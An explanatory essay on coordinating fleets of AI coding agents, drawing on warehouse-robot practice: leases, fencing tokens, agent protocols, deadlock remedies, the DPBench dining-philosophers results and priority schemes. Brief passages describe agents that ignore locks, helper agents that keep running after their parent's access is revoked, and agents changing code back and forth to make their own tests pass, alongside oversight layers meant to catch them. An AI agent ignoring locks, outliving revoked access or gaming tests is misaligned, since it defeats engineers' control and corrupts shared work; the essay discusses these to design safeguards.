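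The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a message that fits this use. According to *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate* (2026), a tool server can answer a call with a question for the user, such as "Delete 3 files?", and the agent's software then sends the call again with the user's answer.

Too many approval requests would defeat their purpose. If each of the fleet's eighty daily changes had five steps and each step took a minute to approve, the two engineers would spend 3 hours 20 minutes each on approvals, on top of nearly seven hours of review. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, caution that people may ignore warnings that come too often. It seems better to require human approval only for irreversible steps and let software release the rest.

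### Fencing tokens

An expired lease doesn't always stop a late write. Many databases check a password only when a connection opens, so an agent that connected in time can keep writing after the password has expired. A fencing token solves this problem. The token is a number that the lease service attaches to each lease, one higher than the last. Every write carries its lease's number, and the database rejects any write whose number is lower than the highest it has recorded.

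Suppose agent 7 gets lease 33 at 10:00, and its machine freezes at 10:04, before the first renewal. The lease expires at 10:10. At 10:11, agent 12 gets lease 34 and registers that number with the database. Agent 7's machine recovers at 10:14 and sends the write it had prepared, because nothing in its record of the task shows that ten minutes have passed. The database rejects the write because 33 is lower than 34. Agent 12 has to register its number before it reads anything. Otherwise, agent 7's write could land between agent 12's first read and its first write, leaving agent 12 to work from old data.

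The lease service can pass on agent 7's lease without waiting for agent 7 to confirm that it has given it up, because the database can reject any write made under the old lease. Warehouse fleet control has to wait for the robot's confirmation, since nothing in the floor can stop a robot from driving onto it.

Fencing works only if the resource checks the number. An outside email or payment service probably won't, so the company would have to route the agents' requests through its own program that checks the number first. Fencing also doesn't deal with work that an agent left half finished.

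### A migration that loses its lease halfway

Agent 12's conversion is an example. It converts ten records a second, so all 10,000 take 16 minutes 40 seconds. Its lease lasts ten minutes, and the renewal fails. When the lease ends, 6,000 records are in the new format and 4,000 in the old, but the program that uses them can read only one format at a time. The table applies the three behaviours from VDA 5050 to this case, assuming the agent restores records as fast as it converts them.

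| Behaviour | What agent 12 does | Time until all records match | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | Halts and reports an error | Until somebody steps in | The program misreads thousands of records in the meantime |
| Continue | Converts the other 4,000 | 6 minutes 40 seconds | A faulty conversion spreads to every record |
| Evacuate | Restores the 6,000 from the backup | 10 minutes | The backup overwrites edits made since the conversion |

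To save time, the agent should undo its work if it loses the lease in the first half of the job, and finish the job if it loses the lease in the second half. But the reason for losing the lease matters more. If the lease service was briefly unreachable, the agent should continue. If an engineer revoked the lease because the conversion was deleting accented letters from customers' names, the agent should restore the old records, even with only ten left to convert. In VDA 5050 the zone determines the behaviour, so a robot reacts the same way whatever the reason. A software team could send the reason with the revocation and keep a default for leases that run out.

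But to continue or evacuate, the agent has to write to the database after its lease has ended. If the database cuts it off then, the agent can only stop, which is the worst of the three options here. The lease service could instead replace the agent's password with one that works for another 15 minutes and only on these records, and give nobody else a lease until the records match. The backup and the list of converted records should be stored outside the agent, so that another program can finish the job if agent 12 has crashed.

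Making it safe to stop is better still. Agent 12 could do the whole conversion as one database transaction, which the database would discard if the agent didn't finish. But other agents might then be unable to edit those records for almost 17 minutes. Alternatively, the engineers could first change the program to read both formats, and remove support for the old one only after the conversion. Any mixture of old and new records would then be a safe state, so agent 12 could stop at any point, much as a grid robot can.

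### What the protocols leave out

VDA 5050 covers the messages but leaves out much of what a fleet needs. It excludes safety requirements, cybersecurity and the logic of traffic management, including priorities, congestion and the resolution of deadlocks. It lists detecting and resolving deadlocks among the minimum functions of fleet control but does not specify how to do either, so a warehouse could follow the format exactly and still jam every day. It also does not settle how responsibilities are divided among the operator, the robot makers and the firm that installs the system.

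Software agents have two comparable standards. MCP connects an agent to tools, and A2A (Agent2Agent) lets one agent delegate a task to another. Google published A2A in April 2025, and version 1.0 became final in March 2026. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), the delegating agent gets a description of the other agent, a task number and the states the task passes through, but has no access to the other agent's tools, memory or plan.

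| | VDA 5050 | MCP | A2A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claiming a shared resource for a limited time | Release zones with leases | No provision | No provision |
| Resolving deadlock | Left to fleet control | No provision | No provision |
| Cancelling work | Possible, but unreliable | Possible for requests and long tasks | Possible if the agent supports it |
| Security | Left to the operator | Rules for login and authorization | Access checks required, but not what each agent may do |

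The core operations in A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* send messages, look up or cancel tasks, and fetch an agent's description, but none of them reserves anything. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* qualifies cancellation with "if supported", so a fleet can't count on being able to cancel a task it has handed to another company's agent.

The two agent standards go further than VDA 5050 on security. MCP's rules build on OAuth, a common system for giving software limited access to an account, and include a way to renew short-lived credentials. AuthZed's *Agent-to-agent (A2A) communication* says that A2A version 1.0 deliberately omits built-in authorization, while AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) says that A2A requires an authorization check on every operation. Both can be right, because an agent has to check whether the caller may see or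 cancel a task, but A2A does not determine what the caller may do for a particular piece of work. There is also some risk of impostors because agents can sign their descriptions but don't have to, as Semgrep's *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol* notes. AuthZed and Semgrep both sell security products, so they have an interest in pointing out such gaps.

The agent standards offer less than VDA 5050 for managing traffic, and the engineers of the example fleet would have to build the lease service themselves. MCP has had no built-in sessions since July 2026, so a server that needs to link several calls issues an identifier, which the agent passes back each time. The agent could pass the lease number, which serves as the fencing token, in the same way.

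Most agent protocols deliver well-formed messages but do little to establish that both sides understand them in the same way, according to a comparison of 18 protocols in *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). If one agent tells another to book a flight to Springfield, the protocols have no built-in step for asking which Springfield. For robots, VDA 5050 largely avoids this problem with a fixed vocabulary. A robot that receives an instruction it can't process must reject the order rather than ignore the part it doesn't support.

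### Agents that do not obey

VDA 5050 depends on robots following its rules. Only a robot's own software stops it from driving past its decision point. Relying on that software is reasonable for a machine that responds to the same order in the same way each time. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov give three reasons why it is less reasonable for agents built on language models: the same input can produce different outputs, messages in ordinary language have no guaranteed form, and their meaning can drift as agents pass them on.

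Permission need not depend on the agent's cooperation. Chan and colleagues distinguish changes to an agent, such as training, from "agent infrastructure", the systems outside the agent that shape what it can do. They compare the first to driving lessons and the second to traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras. A traffic light still relies on drivers to stop, but an expired password blocks an agent even if it has misunderstood its instructions or never received them. If the database, the repository and the pipeline all check permissions themselves, the fleet can tolerate a good deal of disobedience.

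I think this reply mostly succeeds, but outside enforcement has limits.

 

An agent with a valid lease can still write the wrong data. Agents 7 and 12 both had permission for the rounding change and the refund code that clashed with it. To catch such mistakes, Chan and colleagues propose an oversight layer, which monitors an agent's actions and lets a person or a trusted program reject one before it takes effect. A more capable monitor may miss fewer mistakes but costs more to run.

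Helper agents are another weak point. If agent 12 starts a second agent to convert half the records, the helper may keep running after engineers revoke agent 12's password. Chan and colleagues note that ordinary access tokens do not link a helper to the agent that created it. The lease service could make this link by giving each helper a lease that ends no later than its parent's and revoking the two together. Each agent also needs its own login, because engineers can't shut out one user of a shared login without shutting out all of them.

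### Several owners on one site

VDA 5050 is meant for fleets with several vendors, not several owners. The Robot Report's *VDMA* (2026) describes the standard's purpose as running different makes of robot under a single controller. Only that controller may change the zones, and the format has no messages between fleet control systems. Two companies sharing a loading yard would have to work out their own arrangement. Nissan's double dispatch in Smyrna happened within a single company, so coordination between separate owners is unlikely to be easier.

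The example fleet would face this problem if a payment provider's agent came in to work on the refund code. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to fit their actions together, from conflict, in which agents' goals partly differ. Twenty agents working for one company mostly risk miscoordination, which should become rarer as models improve. But the payment provider may want its own fix released first, and a more capable agent could be better at making that happen.

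Even owners who want the same thing can give their agents rules that clash. In an experiment from the same work, researchers trained one version of GPT-3.5 to make way for emergency vehicles by pulling over to the right, as in the United States, and another by pulling over to the left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. These are old models, and the researchers created the clash on purpose, so the figures don't show how common such failures are. But stricter obedience would not have helped, because each model was following its own rule.

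The practical course for a company in this position is to start with the resources it owns. Chan and colleagues note that oversight layers and ways to undo an agent's actions are useful even if few others adopt them, whereas shared protocols and agent IDs depend on other parties recognising them. The company can require every agent that touches its database to get a lease from the company's own lease service, whoever runs the agent. It can also ask the provider to name a person or company that answers for the agent, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. If the two sides need commitments from each other, for example about which fix goes out first, Chan and colleagues suggest commitment devices such as contracts or money held by a third party.

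Giving each resource its own owner, instead of having one operator for the whole site, is enough to prevent conflicting writes to any one resource, but it leaves nobody with a view of the whole system. Suppose agent 7 holds the lease on the company's database and is waiting for the provider's test system, while the provider's agent holds the lease on the test system and is waiting for the database. The agents are deadlocked, yet both lease services have followed their rules and neither has a record of the deadlock.

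## Preventing and resolving deadlock

Agent 7 and the payment provider's agent are stuck because each holds what the other needs. Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971) listed four conditions that must all hold for such a deadlock to happen in a computer that runs several programs at once. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Müller, 2025) applies the same conditions to warehouse equipment.

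### Four robots at a crossing

Suppose a crossing consists of four floor cells in a square, numbered 1 to 4 anticlockwise from the southeast corner. Robot A drives north through cells 1 and 2, B west through 2 and 3, C south through 3 and 4, and D east through 4 and 1. All four arrive together, and each enters the first cell on its route. Now A needs B's cell, B needs C's, C needs D's, and D needs A's.

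| Condition | At the crossing | A way to remove it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exclusive use | Each cell has room for one robot | Build a bridge, so that the routes no longer share cells |
| Holding while waiting | Each robot stays in its cell until the next one is free | Let a robot enter only after it has reserved both its cells |
| No forced release | Fleet control can't take a cell away from the robot in it | Make one robot back out |
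| Circular waiting | A waits for B, B for C, C for D, and D for A | Fix the order in which robots reserve cells |

Since a deadlock needs all four conditions, removing any one of them is enough.

Circular waiting isn't always a deadlock if there are several copies of a resource. Suppose agents 7 and 12 are waiting for each other, but agent 12 could use either of two identical test databases, one held by agent 7 and the other by agent 3. When agent 3 finishes, agent 12 can take that database and no longer has to wait for agent 7.

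### Prevention

Prevention means designing the system so that one of the four conditions can never hold. At the crossing, engineers can rule out circular waiting by making robots reserve cells in numerical order. A, B and C already do so. D needs cell 4 and then cell 1, so under this rule it must reserve cell 1 before it enters cell 4. While A is in cell 1, D waits outside the crossing. Cell 4 stays free, so C can drive out through it, and B and A follow.

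Resource ordering prevents deadlock among any number of robots and resources. Each resource has a number, and a robot may request only resources numbered higher than those it already holds. If robots were waiting for one another in a loop, the one holding the loop's highest-numbered resource would have to be waiting for a resource in the loop with an even higher number. No such resource exists, so the loop cannot form.

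Ordering makes some robots reserve space before they need it. For example, D holds cell 1 while it is still crossing cell 4, when another robot could be using cell 1. One-way aisles, which warehouses commonly use to prevent deadlock, stop robots from meeting head-on, but a robot may have to drive a long way round to reach a shelf just behind it.

Software teams can often avoid the need for exclusive access instead. If each agent edits its own copy of a file, no agent has to wait for another, so files can't cause a deadlock, though the edits may conflict when they are merged. The resources that still need locks, such as the test database and the pipeline, are few enough that a team can number them and have every agent lock them in that order.

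### Avoidance and the banker's algorithm

With deadlock avoidance, deadlock remains possible in principle, but the system checks every request and refuses any that could lead to it. For example, a traffic light in a narrow two-way aisle could admit robots from only one end at a time.

The best-known general method is the banker's algorithm, which Edsger Dijkstra described in *Cooperating sequential processes* (1965). It grants a request only if all the agents could still finish, one after another, even if each asked for everything it might need. The name comes from a comparison with a careful banker, who lends only if every customer could still borrow up to an agreed limit and repay.

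Suppose the example fleet has ten identical test machines. Three agents have declared how many they might need at once, and three machines are free.

| Agent | Holds now | May need in total | May still ask for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 15 | 2 | 9 | 7 |

Agent 15 asks for two more machines. Granting the request would leave one free, while agent 8 might still ask for two, agent 3 for four and agent 15 for five. If all three asked for that many, none could finish, so the algorithm denies the request.

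If agent 8 asks for two machines instead, the algorithm grants them. One machine is left, but agent 8 now has all it can ask for. When it finishes, it returns four, which makes five free. Agent 3 can then take its remaining four, finish and return seven, leaving eight free, which is enough for the seven that agent 15 might request. Both requests were for two of the same three free machines, but the algorithm grants only this one because it leaves an order in which every agent can finish.

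This approach leaves machines idle because agent 15 has to wait until agent 3 has finished, even though agent 3 may never request its other four machines. The algorithm also needs a fixed set of agents and a reliable limit for each one. A coding agent discovers much of what it needs as it works, so its limit would be a guess. The guarantee fails if that guess is too low, but setting it high to be safe leaves machines idle.

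Müller adds that the algorithm can't be applied directly to robot routing. It counts interchangeable units, whereas robots need particular cells in a particular order and claim them as they move. A University of Virginia course page reports no known use of the algorithm in modern software. It says that fixed rules are far more common, and that operating systems that can't rely on them tend to detect a deadlock, kill a program and restart it.

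Fleets do use the underlying idea of checking each decision before making it. Pratissoli, Brugioni and colleagues built such a system for a factory with eight automated guided vehicles (AGVs), described in *Hierarchical Traffic Management of Multi-AGV Systems With Deadlock Prevention* (2024). They call it prevention, but it is avoidance as defined here.

The software predicts where each vehicle will be over the next 100 seconds. If two are due in the same place at the same time, rules choose which one waits. A vehicle that has stopped with a fault gives way, one that is blocking another goes first, and otherwise the first to arrive goes first. Before accepting the choice, the software adds it to a precedence graph for that moment and looks for a loop. If vehicle 1 is already due to wait for 2, and 2 for 3, the software makes 1 wait for 3, because making 3 wait for 1 would complete a loop.

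The forecast has to be long enough for the layout. The factory's longest dead end takes about 80 seconds to drive through, and two vehicles could meet inside it if the forecast were shorter. But longer forecasts take more computing, and in the worst case, doubling the forecast's length or the number of vehicles quadruples the computing time. The factory's calculation takes up to about seven seconds, and the software repeats it every ten.

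In eight simulated hours of deliberately difficult jobs, the new system completed more than 340 transport missions with eight vehicles. The software that the project's industrial partner normally installs completed about 130, but it could coordinate only six vehicles. With six vehicles, the new system completed about 250. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the deadlock check, because the new system also steers vehicles around congestion, which the partner's software did not do.

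The check can't clear a blockage caused by a broken-down vehicle. Changing which vehicle goes first doesn't help, because the broken one isn't waiting for another to move. Pratissoli and colleagues' system can only reroute the other vehicles until somebody fixes the broken one.

### Detection, recovery and livelock

The third remedy is to let deadlocks happen and then clear them. Fleet control, or a lock service for software agents, records which robot or agent holds each resource and which ones are waiting for it. Whenever a new wait begins, the system follows the chain of waits to see whether it leads back to its start. If it does, one robot or agent in the chain has to release a resource. At the crossing, backing D out of cell 4 lets the other three through, provided no other robot has pulled up behind D. In a busy aisle, the robots behind the one reversing have to move too.

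A simpler test is to treat any agent that has waited longer than a time limit, say 20 minutes, as deadlocked. This needs no record of who is waiting for whom, so it also works between two companies that can't see each other's locks. But it will sometimes interrupt an agent that was merely in a slow queue.

Some sites do nothing about a deadlock until a person notices it, which computer scientists call the ostrich algorithm. Müller's example is leaving a maintenance team to find and restart a stuck vehicle. This may be sensible if deadlocks are rare and easy to clear, though a small jam can grow before anyone notices it.

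Recovery can also turn a deadlock into a livelock, in which agents keep acting or yielding to one another but make no progress. Müller describes two storage machines that reach for the same shelf location. Each detects the other and backs away to let it through, then both try again, and this could repeat indefinitely. In a related failure, fleet control clears one deadlock by reversing who waits for whom. This creates a second deadlock, and clearing the second restores the first.

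The usual cause of deadlock is symmetry. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) considers two robots that approach a narrow doorway with the same information and the same incentives. Either could go first, but unless something breaks the tie, they may both stop or both keep dodging. A random delay before each new attempt or a fixed order of priority breaks the tie. Copies of one AI model with the same instructions are prone to the same problem.

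Searching for loops of waiting agents won't reveal a livelock, because no agent in a livelock is waiting. In the example fleet, agent 7 might change a date format to make its tests pass, and agent 12 might change it back to make its own tests pass. Both would look busy all day as they repeated this. The engineers would have to measure progress instead, for instance by flagging any line of code that changes back and forth more than twice.

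### What the remedies cost a fleet

Müller and colleagues compared all three remedies in simulated warehouses with three to nine AGVs, six layouts and aisles of 15 to 45 metres. None was best everywhere. Avoidance generally moved more goods than prevention, especially in dense traffic. In one layout, prevention let only one vehicle at a time into each storage aisle, and throughput fell with more than about five to seven vehicles because they spent so long waiting.

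Detection and recovery did well in aisles of 30 or 45 metres. Under avoidance, a vehicle may have to wait for a whole long aisle to clear, and in one layout vehicles waited less if they drove in and resolved any deadlock afterwards. But there were hundreds of deadlocks in eight hours, and each added a detour of about 20 metres. At that rate, 300 deadlocks would add 6 kilometres of driving and increase wear on the vehicles.

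A second set of simulations added breakdowns. When vehicles were available 99% of the time and repairs took five minutes, seven vehicles using avoidance delivered up to 120 loads an hour. Even ten vehicles using prevention delivered fewer than that. Avoidance also outperformed prevention when breakdowns were frequent and repairs took two hours.

Yet Müller reports that industry still relies mainly on prevention: reserving zones, allocating paths cautiously and separating vehicles in time. One likely reason is that fixed rules are easy to check and keep working if the traffic software malfunctions. A site with spare capacity may also lose little by using them. These simulations had at most ten vehicles, so they don't show how the remedies compare in a fleet of hundreds.

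### Robots that learn to avoid deadlock

Müller mainly asked whether robots could learn to handle deadlock themselves through reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error to earn a reward. The simulated robots moved on a grid, and each saw only a five-by-five patch of cells. They earned reward for reaching their goals and lost it for colliding. In the set-up that worked best, all the robots trained one shared policy, a rule for choosing the next move, and each then applied it to what it could see.

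Müller compared two learning methods, PPO and IMPALA, with two conventional planners. In one planner, each robot searches for its own path as it moves. The other, conflict-based search, plans all the robots' paths before any of them moves. Müller tested each method on the same 100 combinations of starts and goals for four robots, and counted a run as a success if all four reached their goals.

| Layout | Individual search | Conflict-based search | PPO | IMPALA |
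| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocks of shelves | 100% | 83% | 96% | 90% |
| Blocks of shelves with dead ends | 23% | 33% | 100% | 88% |
| Fishbone aisles | 44% | 80% | 94% | 98% |
| Production hall | 34% | 77% | 97% | 93% |

The learned policies were far better where space was tight. Where there are dead ends, a robot may have to move away from its goal to let another out, and the conventional planners often failed to find such a solution. They had only one minute per problem, so more time might have prevented some of these failures. When conflict-based search succeeded, its solutions were usually shorter.

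The policies did not scale to the dozens or hundreds of robots that many warehouses run on one floor. Müller trained them with four robots and then added more. PPO kept a high success rate up to eight robots but failed completely by about 18. Conflict-based search failed sooner, at about 13.

They also transferred poorly to new layouts. A PPO policy trained only on the production hall succeeded in 34% of trials across the four layouts. A policy with the same amount of training, split between the hall and the fishbone layout, succeeded in 58%. A warehouse that moved its shelves would probably need to retrain its robots.

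In a more detailed simulation, with one to four AGVs on single-lane tracks, many of the trained policies made the vehicles stand still. A stationary vehicle can't collide, so waiting limited the penalties, although no goods arrived. Learned behaviour also lacks the proof that resource ordering offers. Müller's results are a reason to try learning in cramped layouts, but they all come from simulation.

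### Dining philosophers with language models

Dijkstra also devised the standard test case for deadlock, the dining philosophers. Several philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs the forks on both sides to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, every fork is taken and nobody can eat.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested groups of five AI agents on this task, all running the same model. At each step, an agent could grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release whatever it held, or wait. Each agent saw only its own two forks and its own record of meals. An agent that got both forks ate automatically and put them down. The agents were told about the danger of deadlock and asked to avoid it, but were not told how. A run lasted up to 30 steps.

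The researchers tested five models and a baseline that chose actions at random. In one mode all five agents acted at once, and in the other they took turns.

| Model | Runs per mode | Deadlock, acting at once (95% interval) | Deadlock, taking turns | Meals per 30 steps, acting at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% (11–47%) | 0% | 13.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% (34–74%) | 60% | 13.7 |
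| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% (48–86%) | 25% | 13.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 77% (59–88%) | 0% | 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% (74–97%) | 0% | 4.4 |
| Random choice | 30 | 13% (5–30%) | 0% | 9.1 |

No model deadlocked less often than random choice. Five copies of one model in the same position tend to make the same move, which is the worst thing they can do here. Random agents rarely move in step, and they often put a fork down for no reason, which frees a neighbour. But they also waste many moves, and GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok all ate more than they did, so a low deadlock rate alone doesn't make a fleet productive.

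The researchers then changed the set-up for Gemini, the model that had deadlocked most often, with all five agents acting at once.

| Change for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Deadlock | Meals per 30 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90% | 4.4 |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% | 4.2 |
| Three rounds | 0% | 16.7 |
| Five rounds | 5% | 16.0 |
| Advice to predict what the neighbours will do | 5% | 17.6 |
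| Advice to wait a turn or two at times | 0% | 8.3 |
| A fixed order for grabbing forks | 0% | 22.0 |

One round of messages barely helped. All five agents announce their plans simultaneously, then act, so if they all plan to take the left fork, none can change plans first. With three rounds, the agents can read one another's plans and revise their own before acting. They then followed their announced plans 76% of the time, which was evidently enough. The extra rounds took four to five times as many calls to the model. Letting agents remember the previous three or five steps made no detectable difference.

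The fixed order added no overhead and produced the most meals. Even-numbered agents had to take their right fork first, and odd-numbered agents their left. This rule is simpler than numbering all the forks, and it prevents the loop just as numbering does. At least two neighbours reach for the same fork first, and the one that misses it waits empty-handed, so the five agents can never hold one fork each. The fixed order produced exactly 22 meals in every run, but distributed them less evenly than any other set-up tested on Gemini.

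### How far the DPBench results reach

The samples are small. GPT-5.2's interval of 11% to 47% overlaps widely with the interval for random choice, so it's unclear which deadlocks less. Even zero deadlocks in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

DPBench also defines deadlock broadly. It counts any step at which every fork is taken and no agent has two, even if an agent puts its fork down a moment later. It also counts runs that reach the time limit before every agent has eaten its target number of meals. Grok's groups averaged 13 meals even though 70% of their runs counted as deadlocked, so agents probably ate a fair number of meals in many of those runs. The reported deadlock rates are therefore higher than the share of runs in which a group got permanently stuck.

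Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the outcome depends on the protocol (the rules around the agents) rather than the model's ability. The evidence is strong for Gemini, but that is the only model on which they tested the prompt changes and longer exchanges of messages. Under identical rules, the five models' results ranged from 25% to 90%, so the choice of model seems to matter too, at least when the rules are poor.

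With ten agents instead of five, Gemini's deadlock rate fell from 90% to 10%, and Llama's from 77% to 17%, but this doesn't show that larger fleets are safer. At the philosophers' round table, the only possible loop runs through every agent, so a deadlock requires all of them to hold one fork at the same moment, which is less likely with ten agents than with five. In the example fleet, any two of the twenty coding agents can deadlock if they share two locks, so adding agents creates more possible short loops.

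### Agents that keep waiting

Claude's groups failed in 60% of the runs where agents took turns, and Grok's failed in 25%, although taking turns should make the task easy because each agent can see the result of the previous move. In the logs of Claude's failed runs, about 36% of its actions were waits, compared with 11% for Gemini in the same mode. The agents alternated between waiting and trying to pick up forks that weren't available. No agent ever held two forks or put down the one it had, so the runs continued until time ran out.

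Waiting is reasonable for an agent if its neighbour is about to finish, but if all five agents wait, none of them finishes. Müller's stationary vehicles had a similar problem, since standing still was safest for each vehicle but useless for the group. Hasan and BusiReddyGari expect that a prompt discouraging waits, or more randomness in the model's choices, would reduce these standoffs, but they did not test either.

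A lock service may not detect such a standoff. If agent 7 is waiting for agent 12 to finish but hasn't requested a lock, the service has no record of the wait. Engineers could require every agent that pauses to register what it is waiting for. They could also limit how long an agent can pause before it must continue or release its locks.

### Two agents and two locks

Software agents also deadlock on more realistic work, as agents using locks did in tests by Lyu and colleagues. A simple case in the example fleet shows how easily deadlock can happen.

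Every hour, agent 7 locks the test database, works for 5 minutes, and then asks for the pipeline while still holding the database. Agent 12 does the same in the opposite order. Each starts at a random moment within the hour. If they start less than 5 minutes apart, each gets its first lock before the other asks for it, and they deadlock. If they start further apart, the earlier agent has both locks or has finished by the time the later one starts, so the later one at worst has to wait.

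The chance that two random moments in an hour are at least 5 minutes apart is (55/60)², or about 84%. The chance of a deadlock is therefore

1 − (55/60)² ≈ 16%

Over an eight-hour day, the chance of at least one deadlock is 1 − 0.84⁸, or about 75%, assuming somebody clears each one before the next hour begins. A short test could easily miss the problem, because any single hour will probably pass without a deadlock. Reducing the 5 minutes to 2.5 would halve the hourly risk to about 8%.

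Locking resources in a fixed order eliminates the deadlock. If both agents must lock the database before the pipeline, the one that gets the database can go on to lock the pipeline, while the other waits without holding either. The drawback is that agent 12 must now lock the database 5 minutes before it needs it.

Engineers should enforce this rule in the lock service rather than only in the agents' instructions. A prompt was enough for Gemini in 20 short games, but Cursor's agents sometimes ignored locks. The service can refuse any request for a resource numbered lower than one the agent already holds. An agent that discovers halfway through a task that it needs a lower-numbered resource has to release its locks and take them again in order. It should then reread whatever it had read, since another agent may have changed it while the locks were released.

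The same rule would free agent 7 and the payment provider's agent, but only if the two companies agree on one order for locking the database and the provider's test system. This is a small agreement, and neither company has to show the other its locks.

Leases are a useful backup because they allow locks to be forcibly released, which removes one of the conditions for deadlock. But automatic renewal could keep two deadlocked agents stuck for most of the one-hour maximum. It would be better to stop renewing an agent's leases once it has waited several minutes for another lock. If both agents then retry immediately in the same order, they will deadlock again, so each should first wait for a random time. If each restarts at a random time within the next hour, the chance of a second deadlock is again 16%, and the chance of two more in a row is under 3%.

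### Backing out an agent that has sent an email

The University of Auckland's *Deadlock* explains that breaking a deadlock inevitably does some damage, because a process has to do something that its program would not have had it do. For a robot, the damage is usually a short detour. The robot reverses to free the cell and keeps its load.

Backing out a software agent can take even less work. If agent 7 has only run tests and edited a private copy, the engineers can discard the copy and start again without moving a queue of vehicles out of the way. But an agent may have acted outside the systems the company can restore. Suppose agent 12, while holding the pipeline, has emailed 200 customers to say that corrected refunds will go live that evening. It then deadlocks with agent 7, and the lock service takes the pipeline away. That stops the release, but the customers still have the email, and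 agent 12 may send all 200 a second one when it starts again.

An agent's own record of its task can also be out of date after a rollback. When engineers restore a database, agent 12 may still have results from before the restoration in its record and continue as if they were true, whereas fleet control has a robot's new position after it reverses. The agent needs to restart from an earlier point in its record, with a list of outside actions that it must not repeat.

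The lock service should therefore choose which agent to back out based on what each has already done. Here it should pick agent 7, which loses only a test run, even if agent 12 started later. The engineers can also hold outgoing emails in a queue until the task is complete, so that backing out an agent deletes its unsent emails. Some emails can't wait that long, such as a question to a customer. The agent should get every lock it needs before sending one of these, because an agent that has no more locks to wait for can't become part of a deadlock.

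## Setting priorities and limiting crowding

An agent can avoid every deadlock and still wait indefinitely because others always go first. Computer scientists call this starvation. The rule for who goes next determines whether it can happen.

Suppose a crossing lets one robot through every 4 seconds, and robots with urgent orders arrive from the main aisle at that rate. A robot with a routine restocking job is waiting in a side aisle. If urgent robots always go first, it never moves. The problem is easy to miss because the crossing is always busy and every robot in the main aisle passes without delay.

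| Rule | Who goes first | Can a robot starve? | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rank | The highest-ranked | Yes | Low-ranked work may never get done |
| First come, first served | The one that arrived first | No | Urgent work waits behind routine work |
| Deadline | The one due soonest | No, if every job has a deadline | Under overload, it favours jobs that are already too late |
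| Rank that rises with waiting | The highest-ranked at that moment | No | An old routine job can delay an urgent one |

Testing the change with the earliest deadline first works well until there is too little time to meet every deadline. Suppose two changes are waiting in the example fleet's merge queue, and each needs a 6-minute test. One is due in 5 minutes and the other in 8. The rule tests the one due in 5 minutes first, so the tests finish after 6 and 12 minutes and both changes are late. In the opposite order, only one would be late. The queue could avoid this by giving a change a later deadline once it is certain to miss its original one.

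Robot S would eventually get its turn if each robot's rank rose while it waited. Urgent robots could start at rank 10 and routine ones at 0, and each could gain one rank for every 4 seconds it waits. After 44 seconds, S would outrank every new arrival and go next. Urgent work would still get a 40-second head start, which the engineers could lengthen or shorten.

### Lending rank to the robot in the way

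Even with a good ranking, a low-ranked robot with nowhere to go can block a high-ranked one. *Priority Inheritance with Backtracking for Iterative Multi-agent Path Finding* (Okumura, Machida and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with a method called PIBT, in which the blocking robot temporarily takes the rank of the robot it blocks. PIBT plans only each robot's next move, then plans again. A robot's rank rises by one at every step until it reaches its goal, then drops back to the bottom.

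Here is a small example. The top row continues at both ends, and the shelves block the corners.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top row | Cell 1: free | Cell 2: robot D | Cell 3: free | Cell 4: robot A |
| Bottom row | Shelf | Cell 5: robot B | Cell 6: robot C | Shelf |

Robot A has rank 9 and is heading west. B has rank 6 and is heading east, past cell 4. C has rank 4 and D has rank 2.

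1. A chooses first and claims cell 3.
2. B chooses next. Cells 2 and 6 would both bring it one step closer to its goal, and both are occupied. It tries cell 6, so C inherits rank 6 and has to choose at once.
3. C can't swap places with B, and A has already claimed cell 3. C is stuck and reports failure.
4. B tries cell 2 instead. D inherits rank 6 and claims cell 1, which is free.
5. The robots move together: A to cell 3, B to cell 2 and D to cell 1. C stays where it is.

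The attempt in step 4 is the backtracking. Lending rank matters if another robot, say of rank 3, also wants cell 1. Without the loan, that robot would choose before D and take the cell. D would then be trapped in front of B, so a robot of rank 3 would in effect hold up one of rank 6.

Looking only one move ahead can waste moves. At the next step, A tries to enter cell 2 and pushes B back to cell 5, so B's earlier move achieved nothing.

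Okumura and colleagues prove that every robot eventually reaches its goal if each pair of neighbouring cells lies on a loop. On such a floor, the highest-ranked robot can always take its best next cell, because the robots in its way can shift around the loop. It therefore reaches its goal by a shortest route, then drops to the lowest rank, and another robot takes the top rank. If no shortest route is longer than 100 cells, twenty robots all arrive at least once within 20 × 100 = 2,000 steps at worst, and most arrive much sooner. The proof doesn't cover floors with dead ends.

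PIBT also assumes that a robot leaves its cell as soon as it gets permission to enter the next one. Many warehouse robots have to turn on the spot first, still occupying their old cell. *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (Tao, Yu and Hu, 2026) extends PIBT to such robots. The extension needed one mechanism to detect robots that block each other and another for robots that are pushed around repeatedly. It plans for up to 1,000 robots within seconds.

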